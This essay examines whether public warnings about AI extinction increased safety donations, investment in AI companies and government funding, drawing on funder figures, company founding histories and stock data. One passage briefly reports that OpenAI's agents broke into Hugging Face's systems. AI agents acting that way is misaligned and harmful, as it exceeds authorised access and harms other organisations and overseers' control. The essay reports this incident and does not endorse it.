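Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, has told interviewers that he became interested in AI safety in about 2009 after reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, and then arranged to meet him. The AAAI panel proposed reassuring the public that same year, and there was hardly a campaign about AI dangers for Tallinn to respond to. He later helped create one as a co-founder of FLI, and he still funds much of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives away.

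Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, was initially sceptical. In May 2012 he published a long essay explaining why he would not recommend donations to Yudkowsky's institute. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had come to see AI risk as much more important and had also revised his opinion of the effective altruists who had argued for its importance.

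Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority two months after FLI's Puerto Rico conference and the January 2015 letter. Support from so many mainstream researchers may well have made that decision easier. If so, a private meeting and the opinion of specialists helped, rather than public alarm.

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who set up their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 and partnered with GiveWell. They looked for a method of choosing causes before they settled on AI as one of them, and they relied on a research staff to apply it. People who wanted this money for AI safety therefore mainly had to convince a small number of analysts, whose job was to read long documents and who gave little weight to headlines.

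The much larger commitments of 2026 have a different explanation. The head of Coefficient Giving's work on AI and biosecurity gives as reasons rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, "unprecedented revenue growth" at the leading companies, and personal experience of using AI every day. It also mattered that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did. The other main reason is that Coefficient expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to be big enough to use the money when it arrives. The list does not include the 2023 statements or any other public campaign.

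Funders have reason to prefer this kind of account, since few people who give away a billion dollars would want to say they did it because a newspaper story scared them. Public warnings might also have affected funding indirectly, for instance by changing the minds of the experts Coefficient consults. But the timing fits the stated reasons better, because Coefficient's largest increase came three years after the statements, in a year when AI systems improved very quickly.

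### Whether the publicity of 2023 brought in new donors

In July 2026, a survey of AI safety funders concluded that the large funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time. AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors. Manifund's November figures, in millions of dollars, mostly support this.

| Funder | Start | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
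|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | AI a priority from 2015 | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2025 | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 2018 | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 2019 | 30 | 100 |
| SFF | 2019 | 35 | 64 |
| Schmidt Sciences | first AI safety grants announced in 2025 | 10 | 20 |

Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient, $409 million, is higher than Coefficient's own because Manifund added together two Coefficient funds, one of which also pays for work outside AI. On these numbers, Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic and SFF will provide about three quarters of the 2026 total, and the OpenAI Foundation roughly another eighth.

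SFF is an example of growth without new donors. Its main funding round nearly doubled, from $34.33 million in 2025 to $63.13 million in 2026. Tallinn provided $34.10 million, almost exactly what the fund had recommended the year before, and Moskovitz, who joined as a second funder, provided the other $29.03 million.

The survey's conclusion has a weakness, though, because it concerns organisations rather than the people whose money they distribute. Longview has existed since 2018, but some of the donors it advises may have become interested last year. Coefficient Giving also takes money from donors other than Good Ventures, and the amount they gave more than doubled to over $200 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. That sum covers every cause from malaria to farm animals, and there is no breakdown of how much went to AI.

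Some donors started funding safety research after 2022. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, co-founded a foundation for technology risk in 2023, and in September 2026 committed €50 million over three to seven years. The Astralis Foundation, which collects money from more than a dozen donors in several countries, expected to raise about $100 million in 2026. Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation gave $10 million to 27 projects. Together with two smaller newcomers that Manifund lists, these donors account for about a tenth of the expected 2026 total. They may well have been responding to the warnings, but they could equally have been responding to ChatGPT.

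Other responses were small or did not last. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, set up a safety fund of a little over $10 million, which is now winding down. The Navigation Fund announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the plan is no longer on its website, and Manifund thinks the money never materialised. Older foundations from outside the movement have occasionally given small amounts. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for meetings on AI risks between leading scientists.

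The Long-Term Future Fund's record shows no sign that the headlines moved large numbers of ordinary people to donate. Anyone could give to the fund, and direct donations supplied about half of its income in 2022, so it should have benefited from a surge in public giving. It paid out $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. The decline does not clearly show that the public lost interest, because the managers blamed friction with their parent organisation over certain kinds of grant, and payouts can fall while donations hold up.

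### Money from the people who build AI

The most important new donors are the AI companies and the people who own them. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in "AI resilience" grants. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the company's early team had thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving the technical problem of alignment, and that the foundation now regards this as only one part of what society needs. AI model safety is therefore one of the programme's four areas, alongside pandemics, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. As of November the foundation had not published a list of these grants, so Manifund's $250 million may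 include much work that stricter definitions of AI safety would exclude.

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued that promise at $112 billion after the company's stock-market debut in November 2026. The company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable and does not specify recipients or timing, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

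Much of this money may go to causes other than safety research. Dario Amodei justified the founders' pledge mainly by the danger of extreme inequality. Anthropic is also putting 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, which it has suggested using to help workers displaced by AI. Olson writes that Anthropic's safety research will stay inside the company.

The publicity of 2023 did not convert these donors either. Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog in 2010 about a charitable donation he had made the year before. Pollard reports that Amodei and another founder, Jared Kaplan, were discussing which charities could do the most good when they were still doctoral students. Long before they had billions of dollars to give, both belonged to the circles that produced Open Philanthropy. Their shares have since risen in value because investors put money into capabilities research.

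PierreChuzeville modelled how much money could reach AI safety, strictly defined. In his central scenario, annual funding rises from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can use only $920 million of that well in 2028 because it lacks people and organisations. By 2032, about $20 billion has accumulated unspent. He calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and the starting point already looks low, since Coefficient expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The more useful result is that all the new money comes from two sources, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. If the founders held one more percentage point of Anthropic, that would add more each year than the whole field received in 2025.

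### What dependence on a few donors does

AI safety seems to rely heavily on Coefficient, which provided about 72 per cent of Manifund's 2025 total and will provide more than half in 2026. This seems at odds with a claim by the head of an animal-welfare charity, quoted by Pollard, that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

A list of several funders may not show that one of them gave most of the money. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the Californian research group named five principal supporters and said that a diverse base would help it stay independent. Longterm Wiki (2026), an automatically compiled database, lists a single grant to FAR.AI from Coefficient of $28.7 million over three years, but nobody has confirmed that entry. If it is correct and the announcement counts the whole grant, Coefficient, one of the five,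 supplied more than nine tenths of a total only slightly above $30 million.

Dependence on donors is riskier when their wealth comes from the companies that researchers are supposed to scrutinise. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. Redwood's money comes largely from Coefficient, whose founders were early investors in OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic. There is no evidence that this affected the investigation. Still, Stan (2026) reasonably argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how highly investors value them. A warning that caused AI shares to fall would also shrink the fortunes meant to fund safety research.

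Donors have taken some precautions against conflicts of interest. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally. When Coefficient invests in AI companies, it now gives the shares to a malaria charity by default. Astralis goes further and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. The first two measures remove a personal motive for going easy on a company, but they do little to reduce the wider dependence on AI wealth, because most of the expected donations would still come from AI shares.

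A donor's disgrace can also hurt people who took the money in good faith. Bankman-Fried is serving 25 years for fraud, and his conviction damaged the reputation of the whole effective altruism movement. Opponents of AI regulation have since attacked the movement. In September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes these attacks as a way to discredit worry about AI before it leads to legislation. Such attacks are easier to make when a few billionaires pay for most of the research.

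### Whether the money produced the warnings

Some critics think donations drove public concern about AI extinction, rather than the other way round. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* argues that Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried put hundreds of millions of dollars into organisations that study the risk, and that this money then shaped research, public debate and legislation such as California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large AI models. The German foundation, which is close to the liberal Free Democrats, wants more openness about who pays for such research and who advises politicians.

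It gives no grant records, but some records support part of its case. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $4 million in April 2023, a month before the centre published its one-sentence statement on extinction. FLI received its very large cryptocurrency gift two years before it organised the letter of March 2023. The Future Fund put $250,000 towards a survey asking researchers when AI would outperform people. Donors now also pay for publicity more directly. FLI funds people who make online videos and other content about the dangers of AI, and *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a nonprofit close to the safety movement is paying for news coverage.

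Open Philanthropy's grants had already helped to build the organisation behind one of the 2023 statements, so it would be a mistake to treat those statements as an outside event that caused Open Philanthropy to give more.

But the critics' stronger claim, that the money created the worry, does not fit the chronology. Many of the computer scientists whom Donald Michie polled in the early 1970s already thought there was a substantial risk of a takeover by machines. Tallinn was a baby then, and Moskovitz had not been born. Tallinn later donated because of Yudkowsky's essays. A $4 million grant to the centre that published the extinction statement also does little to explain why Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

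Forlini also replies that attacks on effective altruism have not made the public less anxious. In a *Politico* poll from around the time of the Pentagon's slogan, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The worry is therefore unlikely to be confined to a paid network, though critics could still answer that years of funded advocacy taught people to think this way.

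Public warnings and private donations have probably each led to more of the other. A few people wrote warnings for a tiny readership, and some of those readers were rich or later became rich. They funded organisations that made it possible to bring much louder warnings to the general public. Donors' influence doesn't always make public claims more alarming. SFF's administrators have said they do not want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. In October 2026, SFF withdrew its recommendation of a grant to one researcher, three days after announcing it, because of things he had said in public.

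## Whether warnings brought investment to AI companies or kept it away

Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk and Dustin Moskovitz paid for much of the early research on AI safety, and all three also put money into companies that build AI. Tallinn and Musk did so partly because the technology frightened them. They expected someone to build it regardless, and they wanted some influence over whoever did. Warnings can therefore bring money to capabilities research, and the early records of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic give some idea of how much.

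### DeepMind's first investors

Sebastian Mallaby, who published a history of DeepMind in 2026, traces the company to a 2009 talk by Shane Legg, one of its three founders. Mallaby told Ferriss (2026), in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, that Legg had predicted superintelligence would arrive in about 2030 and might threaten humanity. When a listener asked how to stop it, Legg laughed and repeated the question.

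By 2010, Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman were looking for money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can do. Few investors were interested. The most promising prospect had been David Gammon, a financier who thought AGI had a "deeply religious aspect" and amounted to finding God's algorithm.

DeepMind's founders reached their first major backer through Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for years. Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a history based on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25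 million at the time).

Fear of AI probably did not motivate Thiel's investment in DeepMind. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history says he was comfortable with DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else believed in AGI, and that he stopped investing by late 2012, when he found it too expensive and too mainstream. Yudkowsky's warnings better explain how the founders met Thiel than why he invested. Thiel's investment was still large for such a young company. Pulse found from the British company register that his fund owned more than a quarter of DeepMind's shares when Google bought it in January 2014, more than Hassabis owned.

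Musk's investment is a better example of fear attracting money. Over lunch at SpaceX in about 2012, he told Hassabis that he wanted to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, and Metz and colleagues write that he soon invested to be closer to the technology. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, says he invested $5 million. Hassabis was raising money for an AI company when he gave this warning, but he gave it privately, so the public would not have known about it.

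Tallinn also invested because he was worried. Fortune (2020) says that he first became worried about AI through investing in DeepMind, but Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) dates his worry to a four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in March 2009, before DeepMind existed. Semafor's order of events fits better with what Tallinn has said elsewhere. He has also said that he did not invest in DeepMind's first round, and that his fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

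Because of their fears, the founders insisted as a condition of the sale to Google that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions, according to Metz and colleagues. Their caution therefore seems to have cost the founders money. The LessWrong review gives other reasons for choosing Google. Hassabis wanted Google's computers, and he was put off Facebook because Mark Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

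Google does not appear to have paid $650 million for DeepMind out of fear of AI. Its chief executive, Larry Page, had watched DeepMind's program learn to play Atari games, and he thought Elon Musk's fears for humanity were a prejudice against machines. Musk may still have helped the sale along by boasting to Page about his own investment in DeepMind.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Musk tried to buy DeepMind and failed. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up programme Y Combinator (YC), emailed him to say that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". The Tech Emails Files lists the email among the exhibits in Musk's later lawsuit.

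Altman combined a warning about AI with a claim that Google was ahead in building it. The warning alone could have led Musk to conclude that nobody should build AI, but Google's lead made building it look like the safer choice. Musk feared that lead. In February 2016 he wrote to his colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and they later reminded him of his worry that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship".

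The founders expressed less of this fear in their public announcement. Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of its opening paragraphs in December 2015. In them, they promised research to benefit humanity, free of any obligation to make a profit, and did not mention extinction. Musk also insisted on announcing a commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever others did not provide.

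Russell and Tegmark cited this $1 billion a few days later as evidence that warnings had not hurt investment in AI. Most of the money never arrived. OpenAI received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, roughly an eighth of the $1 billion in all, according to its own figures, as reported by Fortune (2024). In 2017, one of those other donors, Open Philanthropy, committed $30 million over three years, chiefly to gain some influence over how OpenAI dealt with risk. Musk and Open Philanthropy therefore gave at most about $75 million for reasons related to AI's dangers, and it is unclear how many of the remaining donors shared those reasons.

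By then OpenAI needed much more. In July 2017 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, estimated that AGI might take up to $10 billion in hardware, in an email published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). Nine days later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and suggested the plan was perhaps another reason for OpenAI to change course. They were already discussing a for-profit company because of the cost of computers, so the Chinese plan at most strengthened their existing case.

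Donors who feared AI kept OpenAI going for its first few years. Musk left in February 2018 after failing to get control, and in 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, about seven times everything the donors had given. The investment gave Microsoft a way to build OpenAI's systems into its cloud business. Microsoft did not share the donors' fear, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later said he was "not at all worried" about AGI appearing soon.

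In 2024 Musk sued, accusing Altman of turning the charity into a moneymaking business behind his back. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's contribution at $38 million and reports that, after a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury took only two hours to find that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding on 18 May and dismissed his claims. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying she had been ready to dismiss them "on the spot". PBS (2026) reported that Musk called the decision a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal.

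The court decided the case on a deadline, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. The emails are useful evidence of Musk's motives, since he was spending his own money, but weaker evidence of Altman's, since Altman was writing to a potential donor well known for fearing AI.

In June 2015, Altman and Musk were considering a public letter in favour of regulating AI. Altman proposed by email that they wait until the laboratory was under way and then release the letter with a message about "what sort of constraints the world needs". In the same email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces from the court file, he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He may have been sincere and still have preferred to call for rules from a stronger position.

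### Altman's thanks to Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

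Yudkowsky considers the founding of OpenAI a calamity. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to their book about superintelligence, he and Nate Soares write that they told Altman and Musk beforehand that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), an unsigned blog post, reports that Yudkowsky recalled on a podcast in early 2023 crying alone late at night after OpenAI was created. The post also suggests that Altman may have been trolling Yudkowsky.

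Other sources support part of Altman's post, though he had reason to needle Yudkowsky, who was publicly accusing him of endangering everyone. Metz and colleagues confirm the introduction to Thiel, and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with a part in it. Altman is a first-hand witness to why OpenAI's founders started it. They seem to have accepted Yudkowsky's premise that superintelligence was possible and dangerous but rejected his advice about what to do.

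The claim "more than anyone else" is still hard to believe. In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students showed that a neural network could recognise everyday objects with surprising accuracy. They then auctioned their services, and Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid for a technique that worked. Hinton and his students stopped the bidding at $44 million, almost twenty times Thiel's first investment in DeepMind. Hassabis took the auction as a sign that large companies would buy up the best researchers, and that he would have to sell DeepMind.

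### Anthropic's first round

Dario Amodei and about 14 colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They objected to OpenAI's commercial direction after the Microsoft deal and, according to people Semafor spoke to, thought it was paying too little attention to safety. Tallinn, who had known Amodei for years through Yudkowsky's institute, contacted him as soon as he heard the news and led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million.

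Of the three companies, Anthropic owed the most to investors who were worried about AI. Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors. Semafor does not report how much of the $124 million round was Tallinn's own money, and some of his fellow investors may simply have expected a profit, so the total is an upper limit on the amount invested out of worry about AI. The next round, in April 2022, raised $580 million, most of it from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he shared these worries.

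Tallinn told Semafor that he invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care". This plan makes sense only if other investors would have supplied the money anyway. If Anthropic could easily have raised the $124 million from ordinary investors, Tallinn gained some influence without adding to the total spent on capabilities. He used that influence to get someone he trusted onto the board. If ordinary investors would have refused, his money displaced nothing and helped create a competitor that would otherwise have been smaller or absent. Tallinn saw this problem at the time. He welcomed a company focused on safety, but he also thought that "this is proliferation".

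By April 2023 Tallinn was saying "Plan A failed". Anthropic had not signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, which his Future of Life Institute had organised. He still considered Anthropic by far the most careful of the leading companies, but he was not sure that anyone should be doing such work, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models. Later that year Amazon agreed to invest $4 billion in Anthropic and Google another $2 billion, together almost fifty times the size of Tallinn's round.

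These early sums probably mattered more than their size suggests, since a company that cannot pay its first researchers cannot go on to attract large investors such as Amazon. But if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had never existed, Google, Microsoft and Amazon would presumably still have spent much of the money on other AI teams, perhaps somewhat later. Fear of AI clearly helped determine which companies led the field and how many there were, but whether it raised total investment is much less certain.

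### Doom as marketing

Critics of the industry claim more broadly that executives' public warnings help sell AI to people who do not fear it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made an unusually careful case for this in Undark after the extinction statement of May 2023. He knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were sincere, but he still saw two ways they gained.

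Calo thought that worrying about a distant catastrophe costs a company less than fixing the errors, bias and surveillance that people already blame on its products. He also thought, as Serazio did later, that a warning of extinction makes a product sound powerful, so "doomsaying is great marketing". He expected businesses, government agencies and teachers who heard such warnings to worry mainly about being left behind by everyone else using AI. He expected politicians to worry about losing to China and hesitate to regulate.

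Calo's two mechanisms concern different audiences, and only the second is directly about investment. The warning can bring in money only if an investor infers from it that the product is valuable. That inference is unreliable, since a dangerous product can also lead to lawsuits, bans and frightened customers. Calo gives no example of an investor who reasoned this way.

In another version of the theory, executives spread fear to obtain rules that would burden their competitors. Yann LeCun is one of its best-known advocates. By late 2024 the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance had taken up similar arguments, which had previously been more common on the left.

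The journalist Garrison Lovely replied in The Obsolete Newsletter in December 2024 that if talk of extinction were good for business, most heads of the largest technology companies would engage in it. He found that only one current leader, Musk, had said explicitly that AI threatened human existence. Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos thought it overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that Facebook might do harm, so in 2014 he invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings.

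Lovely also found that Altman and Amodei became more cheerful in public as their companies grew. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about Altman, who in 2015 called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" but left it out when he listed his concerns to Congress in 2023. He had not given up the subject, however, since he signed the extinction statement that same month. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* notes that his later post asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" used some of the same existential language.

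This evidence fits fairly well with the theory that warnings help start-ups, but not with the broader claim that the whole industry profits from them. A young company with no revenue has to persuade people that its work is important, and a warning may help. Facebook already has customers, and more to lose from regulators. Lovely accepts a similar theory. He thinks OpenAI has gained more from warnings than any other company, and doubts that AI companies still need them, if they ever did. He also guesses that Altman believed what he wrote in 2015.

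Yudkowsky and Soares object that the theory ignores most of the people who give warnings. They and various academics were warning of the danger before any of these companies existed, and people with nothing to sell have continued to, including scientists, members of Congress and the late Pope. They add that we can use executives' motives to judge how far to trust the executives, but not to predict how a superintelligent machine would behave.

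That argument is sound, but it doesn't address how warnings affect investment. Calo never said that the signatories were lying, and a professor's honest warning could still make an AI company look valuable. We can only learn whether warnings attract investors by studying how investors respond to them.

Anthropic has talked about danger more than its competitors and has also raised enormous sums. Mallaby attributes its success to its focus on tools that businesses would pay for, especially for writing software. He gives its safety culture some credit, because employees who believe in the mission tend to stay. If he is right, caution helped Anthropic by making it a better-run company, and investors did not need to be frightened or impressed by talk of extinction.

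A model's dangers can also affect profits by leading the government to control it. Mallaby says the Trump administration strongly opposed regulation until it learned how well Anthropic's Mythos model could break into computer systems, and then took control of who could use it. He thinks such control might raise a model's price by restricting supply, or might ruin the company's finances if officials were heavy-handed. He expects investors to do all right because the government wants American companies to stay ahead of China.

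### Huang's claim

On the No Priors podcast in January 2026, Huang complained that talk of the end of the world scares people away from investments that would make AI safer. TechSpot also quotes him as saying that well-respected people had done "a lot of damage", and he estimated that 90 per cent of the messaging was pessimistic. He acknowledged that it was too simple to dismiss either the optimists or the pessimists entirely.

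Huang softened this in March, when someone asked how Anthropic could have better handled its difficult contract negotiations with the Pentagon. "Warning is good, scaring is less good," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026). He did not explain how a speaker could tell the two apart in advance.

Huang named no investor who had been scared off and no project that had lost funding. Nvidia's own record does not support his claim. Its market value rose roughly eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release, from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion by Lovely's figures, and both famous statements of 2023 came out during that time. Nvidia also sells most of the chips that AI companies buy, so Huang gains from almost any investment in AI, just as Altman may gain from sounding important.

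Still, Huang has a reasonable point. Pension funds, city councils and hospital managers are probably easier to frighten than venture capitalists, and some of them decide whether to pay for AI or allow a data centre nearby. If warnings put them off, the loss would be spread over thousands of unannounced decisions. Research on safer products could also suffer, as Huang says, because companies fund much of it from the same budgets as their other work.

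### Investment and share prices since 2021

The 2026 edition of the AI Index continues its annual totals for corporate investment up to 2025, here in billions of dollars.

| Year | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 361 | |
| 2022 | 253 | −30% |
| 2023 | 201 | −21% |
| 2024 | 252 | +26% |
| 2025 | 582 | +131% |

Yearly investment totals are no better than the earlier totals at isolating the effect of warnings. Investment in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement, was the lowest since 2019, which is consistent with Huang's claim. It then nearly tripled in two years, which is consistent with the marketing theory. But the decline began in 2022, before either statement, when rising interest rates were reducing investment and acquisitions in technology generally. The recovery came as AI systems improved quickly and their makers' revenue grew, and warnings continued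 throughout.

No full investment total for 2026 exists yet. Anthropic's stock-market debut that November was a record, although its chief executive had signed the extinction statement and kept talking about AI's dangers. Evidently such talk does not keep investors away from a company whose products sell, but they might have paid even more for one that said less about danger.

Share prices could offer a sharper test, because they react within minutes. Economists use a method called an event study. They first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, and then subtract that expected movement from what happened on the day of an announcement:

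abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the shares' usual daily drift and β measures how strongly they follow the market. If β is 1.5, α is close to zero and the market rises by 1 per cent, the shares should rise by about 1.5 per cent. If they rise by only 0.5 per cent, the abnormal return is about −1 per cent, and the announcement is one possible reason.

Nobody appears to have published such a study of the March or May 2023 statements, or of later warnings about extinction, and it would be difficult to do well. Nvidia's market value passed $1 trillion for the first time on 30 May 2023, the day the extinction statement came out. Less than a week earlier, the company had forecast sales far above what analysts expected, and investors were still reacting. The statement did not visibly hurt Nvidia's market value, but the reaction to the forecast would have hidden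 a modest effect in either direction.

Ordinary noise in share prices can also hide a warning's effect. If an AI company's abnormal return typically varied by 2.5 percentage points from day to day, a warning that moved its shares by 1 per cent would not stand out, even though that would be a $10 billion change for a company worth $1 trillion. Averaging over many companies would help less than usual, because AI shares tend to rise and fall together. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose executives' warnings attracted the most attention, had no publicly traded shares in 2023.

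AI shares fell in November 2026, and on 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5 per cent. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. None of these worries was about extinction, but warnings about AI could have contributed indirectly to the third, because candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses and on electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Warnings about jobs may have helped to make those subjects popular with voters, but high electricity bills would have annoyed people in any case.

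On 30 November, after that fall, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. If investors thought danger would hold up AI products, these delays gave them a concrete reason to sell. The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to about half a per cent below its 5 November close. But in the same week The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had hardly grown in two months, a more ordinary reason to sell AI shares. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so investors had little reason to expect it to cause a general slowdown.

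### Investment compared with safety donations

In 2025 companies and investors put about $582 billion into AI, roughly 1,000 times the $570 million or so that donors gave for AI safety by Manifund's count. With the strictest estimate of safety donations, $220 million, the ratio is about 2,600 to 1.

The comparison is rough because the investment figure includes acquisitions but not what large technology companies spend on their own data centres, and the safety figure leaves out AI companies' own safety teams. A ratio for one year also cannot show what either number would have been without the warnings, or how much safety research would be enough.

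A small effect on investment could easily outweigh a large effect on donations. Suppose warnings were responsible for every dollar donated to AI safety in 2025, which is certainly an overestimate. If they had also raised investment in AI by 0.1 per cent, they would have brought the companies about as much money as they brought safety research. If they had lowered investment by 0.1 per cent, the companies would have lost about $580 million, and the loss would not have been visible in the annual totals or the stock market.

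## What governments funded after the 2023 statements

The pause letter and the extinction statement came out about two months apart in the spring of 2023. By the end of that year Britain had turned a £100 million taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and the United States had announced an institute of its own. The British funding is weak evidence that the statements raised money, because the government had announced the taskforce before either came out and had committed the £100 million before the second.

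### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if AI companies did not agree quickly. They said laboratories were racing to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. Yoshua Bengio signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The letter now has more than 31,800 signatures.

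Two days later the institute explained, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public funding for technical safety research. They named no sum, and funding was a minor item in a letter that mainly requested a pause.

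AI laboratories kept developing new models after the statements. In November 2023 Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for an international summit on AI safety, told MPs that companies would release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times the investment that went into GPT-4 (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023)).

The extinction statement of 30 May was a single sentence comparing the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis among the signatories. According to *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, Dario Amodei also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google, "but notably not Meta". The stated hope was to make extinction a more acceptable subject for public discussion.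 According to a preamble reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks.

The signatories of the May statement did not ask for a pause, a law or any money, so the heads of companies whose work the March letter would have interrupted could easily sign it. The lack of a specific request also makes the statement's effect on budgets hard to judge, because almost anything a government did about AI afterwards could count as a response.

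Later collective statements drew more signatures and made firmer demands. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 134,000 people have signed, about four times as many as signed the pause letter. In March 2026 a coalition released the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which demanded that AI serve people and not replace them. The main demands again concerned what companies should be allowed to build, so a government could have accepted them without spending more on research.

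### Where Britain's £100 million came from

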